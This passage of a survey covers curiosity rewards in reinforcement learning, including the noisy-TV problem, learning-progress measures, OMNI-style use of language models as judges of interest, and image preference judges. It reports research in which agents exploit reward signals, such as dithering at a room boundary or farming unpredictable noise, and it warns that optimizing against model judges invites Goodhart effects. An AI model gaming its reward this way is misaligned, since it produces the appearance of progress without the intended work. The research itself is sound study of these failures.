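Suppose a screen shows 1 or 0 according to the toss of a fair coin, and the model predicts a number p. Its average squared error is:

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

Suppose an agent is rewarded for the squared error of its model's predictions, and a screen shows fair coin tosses as 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.29. Training moves the prediction to 0.5, which lowers the error to its minimum of 0.25. Another screen alternates between 0 and 1. As the model learns this pattern, its predictions might miss by 0.5, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01, giving squared errors of 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.0001. The agent soon gets almost no reward from the alternating screen, but it gets 250 points per thousand coin tosses for as long as it watches them. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television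 showing static.

Burda and colleagues had not seen this failure in the games of their large-scale study, so they built an environment to produce it. They put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent a button that changed the channel at random. The agent received one point for reaching a distant room, plus its curiosity reward. Curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time when there was no television. Adding the television made learning much slower, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

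Learned features did not prevent this because the agent could change the channel by pressing a button. Pathak and colleagues' features ignore leaves and static that change by themselves, but they encode whatever helps to identify the agent's action. A picture that changes when the agent presses a button helps to identify that action, so the features include the television, and the forward model still can't predict the next channel.

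Randomness in the controls can have the same effect. In the RND experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the new one. Burda and colleagues trained a comparison agent that earned its curiosity reward from errors in predicting the next screen. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. Near the boundary, the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it into the other room, so each crossing earned it more curiosity reward.

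RND itself should resist the coin, because there are only two screens to become familiar with. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) gave it a harder test by adding a button to Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the next game image with a random photograph. This trapped both RND and the agents with learned features. The target network always produces the same output for a given photograph, but in a large collection the agent keeps seeing photographs that the predictor hasn't learned. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark of agents that learn without a task reward, also lists RND among the methods that can suffer from noisy televisions.

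Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap in an unmodified game. In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite. The banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent trained only on curiosity learned to keep entering and leaving while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks' positions nor the explosions. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the car covered much less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

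### Subtracting the noise

One remedy is to estimate how much of the error is due to chance and take it off the reward. Researchers call this part aleatoric uncertainty, and they call the part that more data could remove epistemic uncertainty. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' aleatoric mapping agents use a network with two outputs. One is a prediction of the next observation, and the other is a variance, σ̂², that estimates how far the truth will scatter around that prediction. For each predicted number, the reward is:

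r = (squared error) − η σ̂²

The network learns both outputs by minimizing a penalty:

(squared error) / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

Raising the variance shrinks the error term in the loss but increases the logarithmic term. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error. For the coin this is 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

In a grid of connected rooms, a button that produced noise made an ordinary curious agent explore much less but hardly affected the aleatoric mapping agent. In Mario and Space Invaders, the aleatoric mapping agent did significantly better than all the alternatives when the photograph button was present. Without the button, it was about as good as ordinary pixel prediction and worse than RND or learned features. In Bank Heist, subtracting the variance made the car visit more of the maze but earn a lower score.

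The weak point is the variance estimate. A pattern that the model hasn't yet learned also produces large errors, and the network can reduce its penalty by treating them as noise. If the variance adjusts faster than the prediction improves, the reward disappears before the agent has learned the pattern. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to separate noise cleanly from learnable patterns, and that variance estimates can be unreliable on unfamiliar observations, which an exploring agent seeks out.

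### Rewarding disagreement

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five forward models and used the variance of their predictions as the reward, so they didn't need to estimate the noise. Each model had different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. Early on, the models might predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for the coin, which gives a variance of 0.04. After many tosses, all five approach 0.5, and predictions of 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 have a variance of 0.0002. Each model still has a squared error of about 0.25, but the agent now gets almost no reward from the coin.

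The researchers confirmed this with handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both digits. Rewarding disagreement also worked better than rewarding prediction error in the maze with a television, and about equally well in the same maze without one.

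The reward depends only on the models' predictions, so the agent can compute it before it acts. The researchers could therefore follow the gradient from the reward back to the choice of action, as Clark and colleagues did for image generators. They trained a real robot arm this way, and it learned to push and grasp objects. In a test with unfamiliar objects, about 67% of the arm's actions touched one, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent trained on prediction error. The two trained agents differed in both the reward and how it was optimized, so comparing them doesn't isolate the benefit of disagreement. Disagreement also requires training and running several models, which takes a lot of compute when the models are large.

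### From learning progress to compression progress

Later in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. In its simplest form, the agent measures the model's error on an observation, trains the model on that observation, measures the error again and collects the difference:

r_t = e(s_t, a_t | θ_t) − e(s_t, a_t | θ_{t+1})

Here e is the prediction error, and θ_{t+1} is the model after the update. Once the model predicts 0.5 for the coin, its squared error is 0.25 before and after training, so the reward is zero. For the alternating screen, the reward is 0.16 when the squared error drops from 0.25 to 0.09, then 0.08, then about 0.01, and zero once the model has learned the pattern. The agent should therefore stop seeking out both what it can't learn and what it has already learned.

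Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, extended this idea into a theory of beauty, art, science and jokes. He imagines an observer who stores everything it has experienced and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Any regularity helps, as when an observer who knows what a typical face looks like needs to record only how a new face differs from it. Among comparable things, the most beautiful to a given observer is the one with the shortest description. Interest is the rate at which that description gets shorter:

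I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data, O(t) is the observer at time t, B is beauty and I is interest. Suppose a listener's brain needs 1,000 bits to encode a melody at first, and 700, 550, 500 and 500 after later hearings. The melody's interest is the drop in bits from one hearing to the next, which is 300, then 150, 50 and 0. Its beauty is at its highest when its interest reaches 0. A dark room is boring because the observer can soon compress it almost completely, and white noise is boring because the observer can never compress it.

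This gives the same rise and fall of interest as the curve that Saunders and Gero programmed into their agents. But here the peak depends on what a particular observer can learn at that moment, so nobody has to choose where it goes.

Learning progress is much harder to measure than to define. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it, and Burda and colleagues chose RND partly because methods based on learning progress were difficult to run at scale. A single before-and-after comparison is also noisy. In Bhaskara and Wang's 2026 experiment, agents that used this comparison learned less about their surroundings than agents that moved at random.

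### Two recent measures of progress

Hou, An and Du (2025), whose *Beyond Noisy-TVs* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, use a second network to make the comparison more stable. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the main model predicts the next observation and the agent updates it at regular intervals. A separate error model learns how wrong the previous version of the main model tended to be in each situation. The reward is:

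r_t = (expected log error of the previous model) − (log error of the current model)

If the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.08, the reward is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. For the coin, both errors are 0.25, so the reward is zero.

The agent could instead keep a copy of the old model and run it on the new observation. Hou and colleagues prove that such a comparison can give a negative reward even when the model has learned from the new data. If the reward uses the expected error instead, it is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, under simplifying assumptions about the noise.

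Hou and colleagues repeated the test with random digits, and LPM's rewards for the predictable and unpredictable cases both reached zero after about 150 training steps. Aleatoric mapping agents took about 400 steps and favored the unpredictable case until then. The researchers also used a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. LPM agents visited an average of 1,434 places when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 when there was a button that showed random photographs, the most of any method in both cases. In the maze without noise, another method, EDT, which rewards distance from remembered situations, did slightly better than LPM, with 1,276 places to roughly 1,269.

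On Atari games, where the agents also received the game score, LPM was best in four of six comparisons. Adding a photograph button to Space Invaders lowered LPM's score by 3.9%. EME, which scored highest without the button, lost its entire score with it.

Bhaskara and Wang object to one-step progress for a different reason, which is that it counts only the change in error on the latest observation. Training on one observation can improve or worsen a model's predictions elsewhere, so they wanted to reward the total reduction in error over everything the agent had seen. Calculating this directly would mean testing the model on its entire history after every step. But most of the terms cancel when the reductions are added up over a whole training run. If the error on an observation is 6 when the agent sees it, and later updates bring it to 4, 3 and 2, the reductions are 2, 1 and 1, which add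 up to the first error minus the last, 6 − 2.

When the agent values later rewards as much as immediate ones, the total reduction is therefore the sum, over all visits, of the error at the time minus the error that will remain at the end of training. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

r_t = e(s_t, a_t | θ_t) − c_{t+1}(s_t, a_t)

The critic, c, trains on the main model's error just after each update. It only has to learn how hard an observation is to predict, not the observation itself, so it can learn faster than the main model. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays too high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic more data to correct its estimate.

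Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started at the border and took 35,000 steps. The researchers then measured the model's average error on the learnable half, over five runs:

| Reward | Final error on learnable cells |
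|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Rarity of visits | 5.59 |
| RND, applied to the pixel pattern | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so the models of the agents rewarded for prediction error had learned nothing about the learnable half, which those agents stopped visiting within the first few thousand steps. RND did well when its input was the agent's position, which is predictable, and failed when its input was the pixel pattern, because almost every random pattern is new. Curiosity-Critic agents spent 70.9% of their last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random movement and 95.3% for agents given the true noise level.

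Random movement is a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls, so a wandering agent will usually drift into the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method in visually complex environments, and their comparison did not include LPM, disagreement or aleatoric mapping agents. The evidence for LPM is broader because it worked with camera images and commercial games.

### Learnable but trivial tasks

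The fixed patterns in Bhaskara and Wang's grid are learnable but have no other use, and an agent succeeds in the experiment if its model can reproduce them. If a building had an unlimited number of rooms, each with different wallpaper, an agent rewarded for learning progress could keep earning reward by memorizing one wallpaper after another. It would have an incentive to go to the workshop in the basement only if it happened to learn faster there.

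Because LPM uses logarithms, halving the squared error from 0.16 to 0.08 earns the same reward, 0.69, as halving it from 0.0016 to 0.0008, even if the second improvement makes no practical difference. A reward based on the plain difference would favor the larger improvement, but it still wouldn't depend on what was being predicted.

Schmidhuber's definitions of beauty and interest deliberately exclude the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song that reminds someone of their first kiss, because these depend on rewards other than learning. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve the tasks it meets. That is reasonable in a small world, where an agent can eventually learn everything. When there are endlessly many things to learn, the agent has to choose among them, and learnability doesn't show which are worth learning. A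 later system, OMNI, addresses this by using a language model to judge which learnable tasks are also interesting.

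## Language and vision models as judges of what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad range of human-made data, to keep an agent from endlessly practicing learnable but trivial tasks, such as rearranging silverware. People often write about what interests or bores them, so the researchers expected a model trained on that writing to have learned those judgments, even though nobody can state them as a formula.

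### Choosing tasks worth learning

OMNI trains an agent that receives its current task as an instruction. It tests the agent at intervals and keeps a fast and a slow running average of its success rate on each task. The gap between them measures learning progress, after an adjustment that gives more weight to changes at low success rates. If the fast average for making a wooden pickaxe is 40% and the slow average is still 25%, the agent will practice that task often. A task at which it always succeeds or always fails has no gap, so the agent rarely practices it. A falling success rate also produces a gap, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.

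OMNI gives a language model a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well, the tasks to judge, and examples of interesting and boring choices. It then multiplies the practice weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001. An agent guided by learning progress alone would practice making a pickaxe and collecting seven pieces of wood equally often if both showed equal progress. With OMNI, if the model labels only the wood task boring, the agent attempts it about once for every thousand attempts at the pickaxe.

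Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They labeled 15 gathering and crafting tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, which required larger numbers of the same things, and 1,023 tasks that always counted as failures, to represent goals far beyond the agent's reach. They also used BabyAI, a grid of rooms with 1,364 tasks of up to five instructions each, and AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the kitchen.

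| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agents learned more of the boring Crafter tasks too, probably because making advanced tools requires collecting the same materials many times. The language model also did almost as well as an "oracle" that used the researchers' labels. But those labels defined a boring task as one that repeated another task with a bigger number or, in further tests, combined or reworded other tasks. The result therefore shows that the model could recognize redundancy, which is only part of what people mean by interest.

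In the kitchen, where the possible tasks are unlimited, GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not yet pick anything up. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. The comparison methods used randomly generated tasks, which were often too hard, so much of OMNI's advantage here may come from GPT-4's ability to propose feasible tasks.

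In all these experiments, the model's judgments guided what a system practiced, but nobody trained a system to get favorable judgments. Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply if developers do this, for example by fine-tuning a task generator on the model's judgments. They propose correcting the model with new human ratings as often as necessary.

### Environments written in code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also uses language models to write the environments. It keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. In each round it picks one at random, retrieves the most similar tasks and asks a model to describe a new one that builds on them. A model then turns the description into a Python program that builds the scene in a physics simulator and defines the reward. If the program doesn't run, the model receives the error message and tries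 to fix the code, up to five times.

In another request, the system asks a model to compare the finished task with the most similar ones in the archive and decide whether it is interestingly new. If not, the system discards the task. Otherwise an agent trains on it, starting from the skills of an agent that solved a similar task. If the agent fails, the system modifies the task and tries again, and after repeated failures it records the task as too hard.

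This has the same structure as novelty search, but a model's judgment replaces the distance formula. If a robot kicks a ball into a goal at a slightly different point, a formula based on position counts the result as new, while a language model can recognize it as the same task.

In one run with a simulated robot, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected one as uninteresting. After agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. In longer runs that skipped training and assumed every attempt succeeded, the full system produced a significantly wider range of tasks than versions without the archive or without judgments of interest.

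In the runs with training, the full system also had the highest count of tasks that were learnable, solved and interesting. However, a foundation model judged which tasks were interesting for this count, and the system had already used such a model to filter out tasks judged uninteresting. The system also used model-written code to check whether an agent had succeeded. In a study, 50 participants agreed with that code's results 72.7% of the time.

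### How closely models match people's interests

In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) compared people's judgments with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images. They first asked crowdworkers and the model whether each of 1,000 photographs from Flickr was interesting. Both nearly always answered yes, so the researchers showed pairs instead and asked which photograph was more interesting.

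Five people judged each of 2,500 pairs of images. GPT-4o saw every pair in both orders, and for 36% of pairs it chose whichever image came second. The researchers dropped those pairs, and on the rest GPT-4o agreed with the human majority 66.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was 73.8% on pairs where at least four of the five people made the same choice and 56.5% on the others. A developer who needs a verdict on every pair would get lower agreement, about 60% if the dropped pairs are counted as coin tosses.

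GPT-4o still did slightly better than existing methods. Where people agreed, choosing the photograph with more Flickr comments matched their choice 68.0% of the time, and a model trained on Flickr users' favorites matched it 69.6% of the time. There may also be limited room for improvement. When Abdullahu and Grabner trained a small ranking model on people's choices, it predicted 77.5% of the choices on unseen pairs, and the same model trained on GPT-4o's choices predicted 73.4%. The explanations showed some differences in taste. For example, all five people preferred a bird to a metal sculpture of an insect, while GPT-4o chose the sculpture for its intricate craftsmanship.

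Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, found closer agreement on mathematics problems. They asked 63 people with college mathematics experience to rate how interesting problems from a set of 18 were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave the same problems to 12 language models. They measured agreement between average human and model ratings by R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across the models and was 0.72 between two random halves of the human raters. However, the set was small and included "What is 28 + 13?", which almost any judge would rate low.

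The models' ratings of interest also followed difficulty much more closely than people's did. The average R² between difficulty and interest was 0.47 within each person's ratings, but at least 0.9 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Optimizing against such a judge could produce harder and harder problems, whether or not people enjoyed them.

Mishra and colleagues then had three models write new problems and asked people to rate the valid ones. The models that had matched people best on human-written problems were no better than the others at predicting these ratings. The most accurate model had an R² of only about 0.11. This result matters for OMNI-EPIC because its judge also rates tasks that a model has invented.

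### Picbreeder with models in place of people

Judgments of interest also have to guide long sequences of choices, in which each choice affects what is available later. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, recorded thousands of such sequences. Visitors bred pictures much as Sims's viewers had, but with small neural networks instead of mathematical expressions. They could publish a picture for others to continue breeding from, so the search no longer depended on one person's patience. In one line of descent, the published pictures changed from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car.

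Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts text and images. In each session, the model saw 100 pictures from the archive, including top-rated, recent and random ones. It chose one to breed from or started afresh. It then picked parents from successive sets of 15 pictures for 20 generations and published one picture with a title. Fresh copies of the model rated published pictures from 1 to 5. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran each setting six times.

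They compared the archives with the human one on four measures. Semantic recall measures how closely the best-matching picture depicts each of 1,824 nouns. For visual coverage, a program selects 100 pictures that differ as much as possible, then calculates how large a region around each one must be to cover the whole archive. A larger region means a more varied archive. Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to captions written by Gemini. Tree balance is higher when lines of descent branch evenly instead of coming from a few favorites.

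| Archive | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Gemini, default setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
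| Memory of full session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

By default, Gemini produced many recognizable objects, but its archives were hardly more varied than those from random choices. They contained dozens of minor variations on a few forms, such as foxes and fish bones. Gemini also moved in smaller steps than people did. Its lineage leading to a car began with a chrome bird and passed through a driver's seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The sharpest pictures in the human archive were also more refined than Gemini's.

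The instructions may explain part of this difference. Picbreeder's visitors had no set goal, but Earle and colleagues' prompt gave Gemini the loose goal of evolving pictures that resembled familiar real-world objects.

The researchers then tested whether noise, memory and varied agents would make the model behave more like people. To add noise, they replaced some of Gemini's actions during breeding with random ones, since people often choose on a whim. Replacing 25% of the actions made the archives more varied without making the pictures less recognizable, but higher rates did make them less recognizable. Noise did little to even out the lines of descent, because the model still chose where each session started and kept returning to the same pictures.

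### Taste that does not tire

A person who has seen fifty pictures of a soda can will probably want to see something else. A language model's weights don't change while it works, so repetition can affect its choices only through what the prompt contains. The default Gemini agent could see one earlier step of its session, and without that step it tended to publish duplicates.

More memory did not reliably help. When Gemini could see ten earlier steps, visual coverage fell below that of agents with no memory, and several archives filled with near-photographic views of the top of a soda can. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), shows a top-rated list from one of these runs. Every picture in the list is a can lid with an average rating of 5.00. The pictures sent for rating include top-rated ones, so the model probably saw many lids side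 by side and still gave them full marks. Earle and colleagues suspect that a long record of its own choices leads the model to reinforce a goal it has already set.

Agents that could see their whole session produced even more varied pictures, though many were abstract or noisy. Their prompt also told them to avoid redundant pictures and to explain how each one they published differed from the archive, so the added variety may come from those instructions rather than the extra memory.

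Saunders and Gero's curious agents avoided this problem because their neural maps adapted to every picture. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC approximate that adaptation by giving the model a list of what the agent has already learned or retrieving similar tasks for it. This depends on the model weighting that information correctly, and the soda can example shows that it may not.

### Agreement among copies of one model

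Averaging several people's ratings usually improves them because people make different errors. Asking one model several times helps much less. In Abdullahu and Grabner's study, GPT-4o gave the same answer at least four times out of five on 95.5% of the pairs, while people reached that level of agreement on only 56.3%. Combining answers from five copies of a model is therefore close to asking it once, and the copies will usually share any bias.

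Giving GPT-4o different personas didn't make its choices more varied. Abdullahu and Grabner asked it to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, in one of two age groups. They tried all eight combinations on 500 pairs of images and removed the pairs where the order of the images affected the answer. All eight personas made the same choices on the remaining 116 pairs.

Combining different models can bring their ratings closer to people's. Mishra and colleagues measured how far ratings would have to move, on average, for a model's spread of ratings on a problem to match people's. Between two halves of the human group, the distance was 9.5 points on the 100-point scale. It was 21.2 for GPT-5 and 12.4 for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model that came closest of the individual models. Combining three Mistral models with OpenAI's o3 reduced the distance to 9.07, and choosing a combination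 on some problems and testing it on others gave nearly the same result. For GPT-5 combined with o3, both from OpenAI, the distance was 20.6.

Earle and colleagues also tried to create variety with prompts, with mixed results. They had a language model write 1,000 personality traits, such as searching for the yellow of a lemon rind, and gave each session one trait at random. When they used only ten traits, the agents divided the archive among themselves. One agent looking for the red of terracotta filled its share with nearly identical red swatches.

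With 1,000 traits, visual coverage came close to the human level and semantic coverage slightly exceeded it. But 10% to 20% of these archives consisted of busy, mostly gray patterns that people could not interpret. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which cause a network to report something a person can't see. Gemini may have matched a pattern to a trait such as "jealousy" and then captioned it accordingly. Semantic coverage depends on Gemini's captions, so it may have counted these patterns as new ideas.

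### Approving the description instead of the result

OMNI-EPIC's judge assesses whether a task is worthwhile before any agent has tried it. Such advance judgments can be tested with research ideas, because people can rate an idea, carry it out and rate the result. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for ideas from human researchers.

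In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from either a human expert or a system based on the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

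The AI ideas' average score for effectiveness fell from 6.00 before the work to 4.13 after it, while the human ideas' score hardly changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. Excitement about the AI ideas fell from 5.65 to 3.90, but stayed at about 4.4 to 4.5 for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost significantly more than the human ideas on all four measures used at both stages (effectiveness, excitement, novelty and overall quality). They ended below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects, these final differences were not statistically significant.

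The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The researchers also replaced the studies with human raters proposed in six AI ideas with automatic evaluation, because the studies were too expensive. They made no such replacement for the human ideas, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusion. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, so the gap may differ in other fields.

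The raters in both studies were human, so people have this weakness too. A model that imitates experts' first impressions will share it and add errors of its own. *Ideation Arena* (2026) compared 14 language models with experts who had chosen between research proposals. The models matched the experts' preferences on overall quality 59.5% to 72.6% of the time. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. *IdeaScientist* (2026) adds that model judges can favor their own output or reward style.

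A judge can instead be trained on the results of past experiments. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), models fine-tuned this way are the best at predicting which of two research ideas will be more successful. Si and colleagues suggest using such predictors to filter ideas before running experiments, or as a reward for training idea generators. A predictor used as a reward would have to score ideas unlike those it was trained on, so developers would still need to test some of the high-scoring ones to check its predictions.

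## How image judges are built and whose taste they learn

To build an image judge, developers have to decide which people to ask, what to show them and what to tell them to value. They use the finished judge to rank outputs, supply rewards and filter training data. Developers often reuse a judge built for one of these purposes for the others, and its scores still reflect the original raters' taste.

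### A judge that never sees the prompt

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor comes from LAION, a nonprofit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021 to release open datasets and models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the predictor's history from code, documentation and a video. The predictor relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP's image network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the predictor, a much smaller network, uses that list to estimate how people would rate the picture from 1 to 10. It doesn't receive the prompt, so a blurred picture gets the same score whether the user asked for blur or the generator made a mistake.

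LAION used the predictor to filter LAION-5B, its collection of 5.86 billion captioned web images. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the first versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on them. About 625,000 of these, roughly one in 2,000, scored 6.5 or higher, and researchers often use this smaller set to fine-tune generators. By selecting training images, the predictor can therefore shape a generator's output before anyone uses a reward.

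### Judges that take the prompt into account

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained their judge on comparisons between images made for the same prompt. They took 8,878 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion and hired annotators through a labeling company to rank four to nine images for each, which gave 136,892 pairs. Before ranking the images, the annotators rated each one on its match to the prompt, its fidelity (realism, attractiveness and freedom from errors) and its harmlessness. The guidelines counted images that cause psychological discomfort as harmful, and usually put fidelity and harmlessness ahead of the match to the prompt when the criteria conflicted.

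ImageReward consists of BLIP, another model that relates images to text, and a small network that outputs the score. It agreed with annotators on 65.1% of unseen pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues used it to select the best of up to 64 images and as a reward for training Stable Diffusion 1.4. They backpropagated the score through one denoising step, chosen at random from the last 10 of 40, because scores at earlier steps did not reliably separate good images from bad ones. People preferred the tuned generator's images to the original's in 58.8% of comparisons. The training also included LAION images with high aesthetic scores, so two judges influenced the result.

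Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected votes from the people who wanted the pictures. Visitors to a web app typed a prompt, saw two images and either picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The researchers used 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users to fine-tune a version of CLIP, and called the result PickScore. Its score is:

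s = E_txt(prompt) · E_img(image) × T

E_txt turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and E_img does the same for the image. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and T is a learned constant.

PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy. The researchers' friends and colleagues, who served as expert raters, scored 68.0%, and random answers scored 56.8% because ties earned partial credit. Like hired annotators, these raters did not know what the user had hoped to get from the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues recommended PickScore for ranking outputs and comparing generators, but noted that it sometimes ranked a more pleasing image above one that followed the prompt more closely.

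Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired 57 contractors without special training in art to rank images from several generators, along with some ordinary photographs. The rankings produced 798,090 pairwise choices among 433,760 images. Many user prompts contained fashionable style words. For example, about 15% of the prompts in one large collection named the artist Greg Rutkowski, which would favor generators trained on his work. The researchers had ChatGPT remove such words, so the raters mostly saw plain descriptions of content. They told the raters to rank a more attractive, better-made image above one that matched the prompt more closely. The resulting judge, HPSv2, is another fine-tuned CLIP. Wu and colleagues intended it for comparing generators, but other researchers have since used a later version as a reward.

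For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that accepts images, and trained it on a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons. They added 57,759 photographs as examples of high quality. An automatic aesthetic predictor had ranked these in the top 10% of their categories, so the new judge's standard came partly from an earlier judge. To qualify, raters had to match professional artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters then compared each pair, and the researchers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. They also added choices that Midjourney users had made among their own images.

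HPSv3 estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each image's score. If two means differ by 2, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 88% of people will prefer the higher-scoring image. If both standard deviations are 2, averaging over the possible scores lowers the prediction to about 73%. This makes predictions less confident for hard cases, but the 95% rule had already removed the pairs on which the hired raters clearly disagreed. Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to choose the best generator for a prompt, and then the best image over several rounds of refinement.

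They also tested the judges on votes held back from each of the four datasets. The table shows the percentage of choices that each judge predicted correctly.

| Source of votes | LAION predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
| HPSv2 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
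| HPSv3 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 |

The LAION predictor predicted the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users no better than chance, but it beat ImageReward on the HPSv2 votes without using the prompts. Wu and colleagues had told their raters to put attractiveness first, and some of the generators in their test were much weaker than others, so the raters probably decided many pairs on appearance alone. High accuracy on such votes therefore doesn't show that a judge can measure how well an image matches its prompt.

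### What the LAION predictor scores highly

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three collections, examining which images scored at least 6.5. They started with the captions of the 1.2 billion filtered images. Images whose captions mentioned women reached the threshold more often than chance would predict, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people reached it less often. Among the images that reached it, 15,706 had captions mentioning women, 102 had captions containing "gay" or "gays", and none had captions containing "nonbinary". Captions that mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were also overrepresented in this group, and those that mentioned Jews or Muslims were underrepresented.

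Images whose captions mentioned Asian or African people did better than those whose captions mentioned Europeans, but captions are an imperfect guide because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, they often don't mention that someone is white. The 25 most common source websites supplied about 36% of the full set and 52% of the high-scoring one, which drew more heavily on sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work.

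The researchers then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose images come mainly from Western artists of the mid-1800s to mid-1900s. The table gives some of the results.

| Group | Images | Scored 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
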